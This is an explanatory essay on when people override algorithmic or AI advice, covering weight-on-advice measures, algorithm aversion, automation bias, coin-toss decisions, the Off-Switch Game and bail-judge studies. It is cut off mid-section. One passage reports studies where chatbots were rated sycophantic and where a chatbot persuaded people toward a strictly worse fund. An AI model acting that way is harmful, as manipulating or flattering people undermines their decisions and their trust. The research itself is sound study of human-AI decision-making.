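# Overriding computed advice and deciding by chance

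## What can a person do with computed advice they distrust?

Computed advice is a recommendation, forecast or ranking that a formula, a statistical model or an AI system produces. Supermarkets use it to decide how much to order, and doctors can use it to estimate how likely a patient is to have cancer. In many of these settings, a person sees the advice and then decides, and sometimes they think the advice is wrong.

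Suppose ordering software recommends 400 units of a product for the coming week, but the stock manager believes 250 is right. She can order 400, order 250, or choose a number in between, such as 300. She can also let a chance device decide, for example by tossing a coin between 400 and 250. A chance device is any coin, die, lottery or random number generator used to settle a choice.

An override is a decision that departs from computed advice that the decider saw and was free to follow. Ordering 250 or 300 is therefore an override. A manager who never opened the program has not overridden it, and neither has one whose head office forbids changes.

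Companies leave their staff this freedom largely because of private information, meaning facts that staff have and the algorithm lacks. The manager may know that roadworks will close the street outside her shop on Monday. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, by Özdemir and Tenhiälä, examines decisions like hers at an upmarket European supermarket chain, where an automated system proposes orders for perishable goods and staff may change them. Staff left 8,925 of 11,343 proposals unchanged, lowered 1,780 and raised 638. They overrode about one proposal in five, and nearly three-quarters of those overrides were reductions, like the manager's. Staff typically order less when they expect sales to fall and want to avoid throwing food away. The counts alone don't show how often staff had information that the system lacked.

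### How far to move towards the advice

Counting overrides treats 300 and 250 alike, although the manager who orders 300 has given the software some credit. For quantities there is a finer measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The manager started at 250, received advice of 400 and settled on 300. Her weight on advice is (300 − 250) / (400 − 250) = 50/150, or one third. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 250, 0.5 if she had settled on 325, and 1 if she had settled on 400.

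*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes the usual experiment, in which a participant estimates a number, receives another estimate as advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first estimate, researchers couldn't tell whether the advice influenced the participant or the participant already agreed with it. The weight on advice can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A manager who planned to order 250 and cut her order to 200 after the software recommended 400 would score minus one third. Such cases are rare, perhaps under 5%. The weight can also be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the software had recommended 252 and she had moved from 250 to 255, her weight would be 2.5, mainly because the denominator is so small.

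In laboratory studies, people mostly move less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advice. The average weight on advice was 0.39 in a meta-analysis that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite. Few people move 39% of the way, though. Answers often cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because some participants keep their own number, some split the difference and some adopt the advice. The average also varies with the setting. It was 0.58 among contestants on a Norwegian television game show who asked for advice with up to about $10,000 at stake, and 0.54 among general practitioners who received estimates from a cancer-risk algorithm for realistic but hypothetical patients.

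If the manager's guesses and the software's are about equally accurate, the midpoint is usually a good answer. If customers turn out to want 310 units, her guess of 250 is 60 too low, the software's 400 is 90 too high, and the midpoint of 325 misses by only 15. Averaging works well here because the two guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. If customers had wanted 420, both guesses would have been too low, and the midpoint would have missed by 95, the average of the two separate errors (170 and 20). In that case, averaging does no better or worse than picking one of the two numbers at random would do on average.

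When one source is more accurate than the other, it deserves more than half the weight. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model this by treating trust as perceived precision. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's errors, so a source whose guesses scatter widely around the truth has low precision. If *r* is the precision that the manager attributes to the software, divided by the precision she attributes to her own first estimate, then her final estimate in their model is

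(first estimate + *r* × advice) / (1 + *r*)

and her weight on advice works out as *r* / (1 + *r*). This gives her move to 300 a meaning. A weight of one third corresponds to *r* = 0.5, so she is acting as if the variance of the software's errors were twice that of her own. Equal precision gives a weight of one half. If the advice were the average of four independent people, each as good as she is, *r* would be 4 and the weight 0.8.

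The precision in this formula is what she believes it to be, and she may be mistaken. Algorithm aversion means relying on computed advice less than its accuracy warrants, or less than on equally good human advice. Algorithm appreciation means giving computed advice more weight than the same advice from a person. The latter term comes from *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019).

### Three reasons for distrust

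A weight of one third shows how much the manager distrusts the software, but not why. She may think its advice is inaccurate, think it serves the wrong goal, or not know how good it is. These reasons call for different responses, and the standard theory of rational choice helps to distinguish them.

That theory ranks options by expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5 and the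 theory ranks taking it higher.

The manager's problem has the same form. Suppose demand will be either 250 or 400 units, each unit sold earns $2, each unsold unit loses $1, and she cares only about the money.

| | Demand is 250 | Demand is 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 250 | $500 | $500 |
| Order 400 | $350 | $800 |

If both levels of demand are equally likely, ordering 400 is worth an average of 0.5 × $350 + 0.5 × $800 = $575, compared with a certain $500. Ordering 400 has the higher average whenever the probability of high demand is above one third. So she could think low demand is more likely and still do best on average by following the software.

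Distrusting the software's accuracy means distrusting its probabilities. If the software has no record of the roadworks, for example, its probability of high demand is too high, and the true figure may well be below one third. She can use what she knows by entering the roadworks into the system or adjusting the order herself. It also makes sense to choose a number between hers and the software's, since both are guesses at the same quantity.

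Suppose the software has the probabilities right, but leftover units cost her shop $5 each instead of $1, because she has to pay someone to take them away. Ordering 400 when demand is 250 then loses $250. At even odds, the order of 400 is worth $275 on average, well below the safe $500, so she should order 250. A better forecast would not have revealed this, because the software was optimizing for a different goal from hers. The remedy is to enter the right costs and compute again. Splitting the difference between 400 and 250 is a poor substitute, because the software chose 400 using a leftover cost that doesn't apply to her shop.

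According to van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, store managers may change automated orders because they think the system falls short of the best order, or because their own incentives differ from the system's objective of minimising cost. In the five supermarkets they studied, managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, probably because the system ignored the cost of handling goods inside the store, which the managers had to deal with. An outsider who saw only the changed orders could easily have mistaken this for a disagreement about demand.

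The hardest case is software of unknown quality. Perhaps the shop installed it last week and nobody has compared its recommendations with actual sales. The manager has no reason to think that 400 is too high or that the software has the wrong goal, but she doesn't know how reliable its recommendations are. Economists call this ambiguity, meaning uncertainty in which the probabilities are unknown.

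Daniel Ellsberg, an economist, showed in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that people treat ambiguity differently from ordinary risk. He described two urns, each with 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black, and the other holds red and black in an undisclosed proportion. Offered $100 for drawing a particular colour, most people do not mind which colour they bet on within either urn. But whether they bet on red or black, they prefer the urn with the known proportion.

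No set of probabilities fits both preferences. If red is more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, black must be less likely in the known urn, since the two chances add up to one in each urn. Ellsberg concluded that people estimate the odds and separately judge how far to rely on the information behind that estimate. In his words, they ask "How much do I really know about the problem?" He added that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the sources are unreliable or contradict each other. Two incompatible numbers stated with confidence, such as 400 and 250, would create this kind of ambiguity.

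Theorists disagree about whether this second judgement should affect a choice. Expected utility is still the prevailing theory, but a companion entry in the same encyclopedia, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. The practical remedy for the manager is to find out how good the software is, for instance by comparing its recommendations with what customers later buy, but that takes time and this week's order is due now.

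She can calculate regret, the gap between what a choice earned and what the best available choice would have earned, without knowing any probabilities. In the table above, ordering 400 when demand is 250 earns $350, but the best order would have earned $500, so the regret is $150. Ordering 250 when demand is 400 earns $500, but the best order would have earned $800, so the regret is $300. If these are her only two options and she wants to keep her largest possible regret as small as she can, she should follow the software and order 400, even though she has no idea how good it is.

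### Two uses for a coin

Someone who cannot choose between the software's number and her own may be tempted to toss a coin. The popular image of deciding by chance comes from fiction. In a 1953 Donald Duck comic by Carl Barks, a professor converts Donald to "flipism", the philosophy of deciding everything by coin toss. In Luke Rhinehart's novel *The Dice Man* (1971), a psychiatrist makes his daily decisions by rolling a die. Both characters use the chance device as a decider, meaning they follow its result.

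Tossing a coin to choose between the two orders is an example of a mixed strategy, a plan that assigns a probability to each option and selects one by chance. A fair coin gives 400 and 250 a probability of one half each. If the manager leaned towards the software without fully trusting it, she could roll a die and order 400 on a one to four and 250 on a five or six.

Tossing a coin to choose between the software's number and one's own gives an order of either 250 or 400 in any single week, with the full error of whichever number comes up. Over many weeks, the orders average 325 and the advice gets an average weight of one half, as they would if the person ordered the compromise of 325 every week. But in the week when customers wanted 310 units, the coin-toss order would have been off by 60 or 90, or 75 on average, while the compromise was off by only 15. Measured by the size of the error,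 the compromise is never worse than the coin's average. Some decisions allow no compromise, however. A surgeon either operates or does not, so the options are to follow the advice, override it or toss a coin.

Judged by expected utility, a coin can never beat the better of the two options, because its value is their average ($537.50 in the table at even odds). It can still serve as a benchmark for human judgement, because its overrides use no information about the shop. If the manager's overrides turn out no better than a coin's, her private information is not improving her decisions, however well she knows her customers.

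A coin can also serve as a prompt that the manager never means to obey. She assigns an order of 400 to heads, tosses heads, and notices that she is disappointed. She realizes from her disappointment that she wanted to order 250, and does so. A coin used this way doesn't have to be fair, whereas a coin used to make the decision has to follow the probabilities in the plan.

The prompt reveals a preference, so it suits choices that depend on what a person wants, such as whether to move to another city. It helps less with the stock order. Her disappointment may reflect years of watching what customers buy, and so carry some information about demand, or it may reflect a dislike of the new software. The toss gives her no way to tell which.

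## When do people reject computed advice, and why?

The stock manager who cuts an order because of roadworks has a good reason to override the software. Psychologists have been more interested in people who reject a formula's advice for no apparent good reason, even after seeing that it predicts better than they do. Early experiments used simple statistical models, and many recent ones use chatbots.

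### The founding experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict how well MBA students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In a practice round before the predictions that counted for money, one group compared the model's predictions with the real results, another made its own predictions and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Each participant then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's accuracy or their own.

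In the first experiment, roughly two-thirds of the people who had not watched the model predict MBA results chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. The model predicted better than the participants, but MBA results are hard to predict, so anyone who watched it also saw it make mistakes. Even people who had seen the model beat them were less likely to choose it. The researchers named this pattern algorithm aversion.

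Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. In one of their experiments, about 200 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received an estimate as advice, and could then revise their guess. Everyone received the same estimate, the average guess of several hundred earlier participants. The researchers told one group that it came from an algorithm and the other that it came from people. On average, people moved their guess 45% of the way toward the advice when they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they were told it came from people.

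Under the precision formula, a weight of 0.45 means treating the adviser as about 0.8 times as precise as oneself, and a weight of 0.30 means about 0.4 times. Both are low for an average of several hundred guesses, which is usually much more accurate than any single guess. These participants underused the advice, which is algorithm aversion, but the comparison between the two labels shows algorithm appreciation. Some studies seem to contradict each other only because they use different standards of comparison.

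### How both results can hold

The two papers agree where their conditions match. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the advice turn out wrong, and neither did Dietvorst and colleagues' control group, most of whom chose the model. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm they know little about, and less willing once they have seen it make mistakes.

Whether people reject computed advice also depends on who would decide instead. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore confidence in oneself, which makes people discount human advice too. Most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were choosing between the model and themselves.

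Their participants also had to either adopt the model's predictions entirely or not use them. Someone guessing a weight from a photograph, by contrast, can move their estimate a third of the way towards the advice. A person willing to average a model's prediction with their own may still refuse it if they have to adopt it entirely, and researchers will record that as a rejection.

Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, such as recommending a date, than for tasks that seemed to be a matter of measurement, such as forecasting a share price. How subjective a task seems depends partly on how it is described, so changing the description can change how much people resist the same algorithm.

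Expertise can make people more resistant to advice. Logg and colleagues asked national security professionals and members of the public to make forecasts. The professionals gave less weight to advice than the public did, whether it came from an algorithm or from people. Experts have good reason to do this when they have private information, but in this experiment the professionals' confidence made their forecasts less accurate.

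### Recent experiments with AI advice

When asked, people often say they would rather get advice from a person than from an AI system. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) describes research in which investors distrusted advice from ChatGPT, perhaps more than advice from an unnamed "AI model". This contradicted other recent research, which suggested that familiarity makes people trust a technology more.

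People's stated preferences about advisers are a poor guide to how they use advice. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), describes three experiments on this by Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, with more than 1,250 people. Participants first said whether they would rather have a human or an AI adviser for financial decisions, and most chose the human. They then made investments with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could change the amount. They adjusted their investments about as far towards the AI's advice as towards the human's. In one of the experiments, people who trusted AI less were more likely to want a human adviser, but they were no less responsive to the AI's recommendations.

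An earlier conference poster, Musso and Kappes's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), probably describes the first two of these experiments in more detail. In an investment game, 138 people played 32 rounds and 578 played 26. Their average preference was about 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), a slight lean towards humans. They gave advice an average weight of 0.43, with no difference between AI and human advisers. People with strong preferences gave more weight to the kind of adviser they favoured, but most participants had only mild preferences, so this made little difference to the average.

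Conversely, people can rate an AI adviser highly without its advice changing their decision. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how to donate money after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Their donations were much the same in all three conditions. Because human advice had no effect either, the result doesn't settle whether people discount AI advice.

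The evidence is mixed. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates people who only judge advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong "human superiority effect" for the second group. Musso and Kappes's result may not carry over to advice about health or relationships, because they used a repeated game about money, a setting where many people expect a computer to be competent.

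In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw a portfolio that a chatbot had recommended, either an aggressive one concentrated in a few products or a conservative one spread more widely, and could revise their own. Half of the participants also got a short explanation of the recommendation.

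The researchers placed every final portfolio on a scale from 0, the conservative recommendation, to 1, the aggressive one. On average, the two groups would have been at the same point if everyone had ignored the advice, and one unit apart if everyone had followed it completely. They were about 0.37 apart. Of all participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved in the recommended direction, by about half of the suggested change. Half of 81% is about 40%, which is close to the overall figure. The explanations made no detectable difference.

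These numbers are close to older results about advice in general. The figure is 0.37 in the pension experiment, 0.43 in Musso and Kappes's poster, and 0.39 in the meta-analysis that Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite. The measures differ somewhat, and Choi and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their experiment doesn't test algorithm aversion. They also ran it in spring 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. Still, in both experiments people treated AI advice much as they usually treat advice from anyone, taking it into account but giving more than half of the weight to their own judgment.

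### Following advice that is wrong

People also misuse computed advice by following it when it is wrong, despite other evidence that should have stopped them. This tendency is called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computerised aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed some wrong instructions even though accurate instruments in front of them showed otherwise. People who worked without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

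Researchers call the missed events errors of omission and the obeyed instructions errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, since checking an aid that is nearly always right rarely turns up a mistake.

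In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond to bad AI advice when they can decline to answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They picked details that a language model was unlikely to know, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

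In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers to rule out technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. In a later experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, and the effect was just as large.

People with access to the AI were also more confident and less often right. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 30 without the AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake. Across the conditions with no money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI. This drop matters more than the missing "I don't know" answers, because some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. If they had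 used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers but just as many right ones.

In some conditions, the researchers paid participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one, and did neither if they declined to answer, so answering was worthwhile only for someone more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers repeated this rule before every question, participants with AI got 16% right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, losing about 6 cents per question. Those without AI got 27% right, declined 41% and got about 32% wrong, losing half a cent per question. The money made people more careful. They asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and more of their answers were right.

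But the participants were less foolish than these figures suggest. Someone who usually gets good answers from a chatbot has little reason to expect it to fail on a question about a film, and the researchers had selected questions on which it would. The researchers did not test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. Answering more questions would often be an improvement then.

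In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds. One was strictly better, and anyone who looked carefully could tell which. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

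Dislike of machines can't by itself explain why people reject computed advice. An explanation has to account for why the same sort of person who makes a bad investment on a chatbot's advice might abandon a statistical model that predicts better than they do.

### Errors, risk and control

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people reject computed advice because they judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. The best test is in their original experiments, where some participants saw both the model and a human forecaster make mistakes. These participants lost confidence in the model more quickly than in the human, although the model's mistakes were smaller on average.

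It could be partly reasonable to lose more confidence in a machine than in a person after each makes the same error. If I expect a machine to be nearly perfect and expect people to make mistakes, I learn more from the machine's error, so my opinion of the machine should fall further. But it should fall only as far as the machine's record justifies. People who had seen that the model forecast more accurately than the human, and still bet on the human, had lowered their opinion of the model too far.

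This explanation fits the chatbot experiments quite well. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants had no marked practice round, so they hadn't seen the AI make errors about films that they could judge harshly. Watching a machine perform can also improve people's opinion of it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) describes a study in which people felt more positive about ethical advice from AI after seeing how good it could be. The effect probably depends on whether the machine does better or worse than people expected. MBA results are so unpredictable that even an excellent model will disappoint people.

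Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different reason why people reject algorithms in unpredictable fields. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity to Forecasting Error* (2020), they argued that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, but much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. Someone who feels this way will favour a method that is occasionally exactly right, even if its average error is larger.

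Suppose that the stock manager's software misses demand by 40 units every week. Her own guesses are exactly right in half of the weeks and miss by 100 units in the other half, so her average error is 50, and the software is better by that measure. Now suppose that her displeasure grows with the square root of the miss, so that a miss four times as large feels only twice as bad. The software's steady miss of 40 then causes her √40, or about 6.3, units of displeasure a week. Her own guesses cause 0 in good weeks and √100 = 10 in bad ones, an average of 5, so she prefers her own guesses.

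If the product had steadier sales and the software missed by only 16 units, its penalty would fall to √16 = 4, and she would switch to the software even if her own guesses stayed as they were. Dietvorst and Bharti found this pattern in nine studies with 4,820 participants. People were less willing to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They chose the method that seemed more likely to give a near-perfect answer and, other things being equal, preferred the method whose performance varied more.

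Whether this preference is a mistake depends on what errors cost. The manager loses money by following it if every unsold or missing unit costs the shop the same amount, but it is the right way to choose in a competition that pays only for an exact guess.

Another explanation is that people don't like handing over a decision completely. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) by asking participants to predict students' scores on a standardised test. Participants could use a model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose to use it when they had to accept its predictions unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

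In a further experiment, people who could change the predictions by only 2 percentiles were about as willing to use the model as people who could change them by 10. They seemed to want some say in the result, however small. This suggests that letting users make small changes could make them more willing to use a good model without making its predictions much worse. It also suggests that the 2015 experiments, in which people had to accept or reject the model outright, made them look more hostile to it than they would have been in a job where they could alter its output. The supermarket staff, who were free to change any proposed order, left almost four in five unchanged.

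### Experience, blame and feedback

Workers often have years of experience that computed advice may contradict, whereas laboratory participants usually know little about the task beyond what the researchers tell them. Meng Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied software that recommends where drivers without a passenger should go next. Drivers were more likely to disregard a recommendation when it conflicted with their own past experience, and they also followed the example of other drivers.

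A driver who has waited near a stadium on five Friday evenings and found a passenger quickly each time has useful evidence about that place, but the platform may have records of thousands of such evenings. The behaviour of other drivers is harder to interpret. They may know about a concert that is missing from the software's data, or they may all be copying one another, in which case twenty cars in the same street provide little more information than one.

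Drivers may also have different goals from those the software was designed to serve, as the supermarket managers did. The company running a platform wants drivers spread across the city so that no passenger waits too long, whereas each driver wants the next good fare. Researchers can't easily tell from field data on who followed which recommendation whether drivers ignored advice for this reason or because they doubted the forecast.

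In the pension experiment, some participants wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommended one in every respect. They revised it as much as other participants did, but less of the change was toward the advice. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some participants may have formed them to justify it.

People who decide on behalf of others also have to think about blame. If a bail judge releases a defendant who then commits a violent crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out when a detained defendant would have caused no trouble. A judge who worries about her reputation therefore has a reason to be strict, whatever the defendant's risk.

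In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky to compare bail cases in which judges received an algorithmic recommendation with cases in which they did not. She separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction behind it. Recommendations to be lenient raised the rate of lenient decisions by 40% or more in borderline cases. Albright interprets this as a sign that the recommendations protected judges from blame, since a judge could point out that she had followed the official advice if a released defendant committed a crime.

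The result concerns judges who accepted advice, but the same reasoning predicts that people will reject advice when following it doesn't protect them. A doctor who expects a court to hold her responsible for every missed cancer may order a scan that the software rates as unnecessary. If she thinks a court would ask why she ignored the software, she may skip the scan. Albright's evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it, because judges might also have read the recommendation as what the state wanted from them. Whether departing from the advice made the judges' decisions more accurate is a separate question.

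Blame can also discourage blind obedience. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The type of accountability seems to matter, because people have a reason to check the advice if they are accountable for accuracy, but to accept it if they are accountable for following procedure.

People sometimes can't find out how good the advice is, although the explanations so far assume they can. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan (2023) showed why mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their model, a decision-maker supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. After each one, she updates her belief about whether the machine is better than she is, but she learns whether the machine was right only if she decides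 to act.

A doctor's own decisions affect what she learns about the quality of a machine's advice. If the machine advises against a biopsy and she performs one anyway, the laboratory result shows who was right. If it recommends a biopsy and she overrules it, there is no result to check the advice against. Suppose the machine recommends a biopsy for 100 patients, 60 of whom have cancer, and she disagrees in every case. If she always overrules it, she will see none of those 60 successes, at least not soon enough to connect them with the advice.

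De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that, under some conditions, an idealised decision-maker who gets biased feedback never makes up her mind about whether a machine is better than she is. She keeps consulting it and regularly overruling it, however many cases she sees. Under other conditions, she may become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't. Neither outcome requires any dislike of machines or any mistake in updating beliefs. The theorem shows that biased feedback could produce persistent overriding, but not how often it does.

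The stock manager has the same problem. If the software recommends 400 units and she orders 250, and all 250 sell, she knows that demand was at least 250 but not whether it was 260 or 500. If she had ordered 400, she would have learned the exact demand unless all 400 had sold. Each time she cuts an order, she loses some of the information that could have shown whether the cut was a good idea. Most overrides in the supermarket records were reductions, so the staff there may have had the same problem.

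### When is rejection a mistake?

All of these explanations can seem to imply that rejecting advice is a mistake, and sometimes it is. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this in favour of their own judgement.

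In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. Participants used the shape of each pictured aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

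The researchers looked at responses to the easier pictures with AI advice and sorted them by whether the advice was right and whether the participant followed it. They classed 9.0% of the public's responses and 3.9% of the cadets' as automation bias. Algorithm aversion, which they defined as rejecting correct advice, accounted for 45.1% of the public's responses and 44.4% of the cadets'. These figures do not necessarily mean that both groups rejected correct advice nearly half the time.

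The figures don't support that conclusion. The researchers counted a participant as following the advice only if she changed her answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, got the same answer from the AI, and kept her answer therefore seems to have been counted as averse to the advice. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and about 44% of those 1,180 trials, or roughly 520, came with AI advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, but the number should have been much smaller if the researchers had left out those in which the AI agreed with the participant. So the 45% probably includes many people who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

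There is a deeper difficulty, which would remain even if the count included only disagreements. The researchers made the advice right in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half, so on a question with two possible answers it was no better than a coin toss. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, the advice is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the advice is

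*a*(1 − *p*) / [*a*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

When a person and the advice disagree, the advice is more likely to be right than wrong only if it is more accurate than she is, so she should change her answer only in that case. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time. If they had stayed that accurate under time pressure, advice that was right half the time would have been right in only 23% of disagreements. A cadet who ignored the AI would then have got the most answers right, but also the highest possible score for algorithm aversion.

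The researchers described some of the advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, but didn't mention that the advice was right only half the time. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested advisers, which was sensible given what they had heard. The public responded almost equally to both. Their own answers had been right only 52% of the time in practice, so changing them could make little difference to their accuracy.

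Whether a rejection was irrational depends on what the person could have known about the advice, and whether it made the decision worse depends on how good the advice was compared with the person's own answer. Dietvorst and colleagues could conclude that their participants chose badly because they had measured the model's accuracy and shown it to the participants. Few of the later experiments justify that conclusion. Musso and Kappes did not test whether the investment advice was profitable. In the pension experiment, the aggressive recommendation led people to take more risk for a higher expected return than the conservative one did, with no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. Someone who moved only halfway towards either recommended portfolio may have wanted a different amount of risk.

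## Do human overrides improve decisions?

Letting people override an algorithm is worthwhile if their overrides prevent more harm than they cause. That depends on how often the person and the algorithm are each wrong, and on how harmful their mistakes are.

### What a veto is worth

The simplest override is a veto, in which a person allows or stops an action proposed by an algorithm. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed a robot designed to serve a human without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while she decides whether to press its off switch. They proved that if she stops every harmful action and no others, waiting is never worse for her than the other two options.

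Suppose the stock manager's software proposes a new product that will earn $10,000 with probability 0.6 and lose $10,000 with probability 0.4. If she accepts every such proposal, she earns an average of $2,000 per proposal. If she could spot and block every product that would lose money, the average would rise to $6,000 per proposal, counting the blocked ones as zero.

Real managers make mistakes. If she blocks a good product with probability *e*, and lets a bad one through with the same probability, her average is

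0.6 × (1 − *e*) × $10,000 − 0.4 × *e* × $10,000 = $6,000 − $10,000 × *e*

With her veto, she earns more than the $2,000 she would get by accepting every proposal only if her error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. If *e* is 0.2, she earns $4,000, so her veto adds $2,000. If she decided each proposal by coin toss, *e* would be 0.5 and she would earn $1,000.

The threshold of 0.4 is also the share of the software's proposals that are bad. When gains and losses are the same size, a veto helps only if the person is wrong less often than the software. A veto can therefore become harmful as the software improves, even if the person gets no worse. If 90% of the software's proposals were good, accepting them all would earn an average of $8,000, and the manager with an error rate of 0.2 would reduce that to $7,000.

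Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler is unlikely to understand what, if anything, is wrong with the car's driving.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

Error rates are hard to measure in bail cases because nobody sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

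One study covered 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. The scores came from a simple points system that used facts such as age and previous convictions. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

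The law required the judges to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime) low. Because the judges and the algorithm had the same official goal, comparing them is fairer than comparing the supermarket managers with their software, which did not account for the managers' handling costs.

A strict judge might have a low misconduct rate because she releases few people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated the misconduct rate had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrode the algorithm only because she was stricter than its designers would match this rate exactly. She would do better or worse only if she ranked defendants' risk differently from the algorithm.

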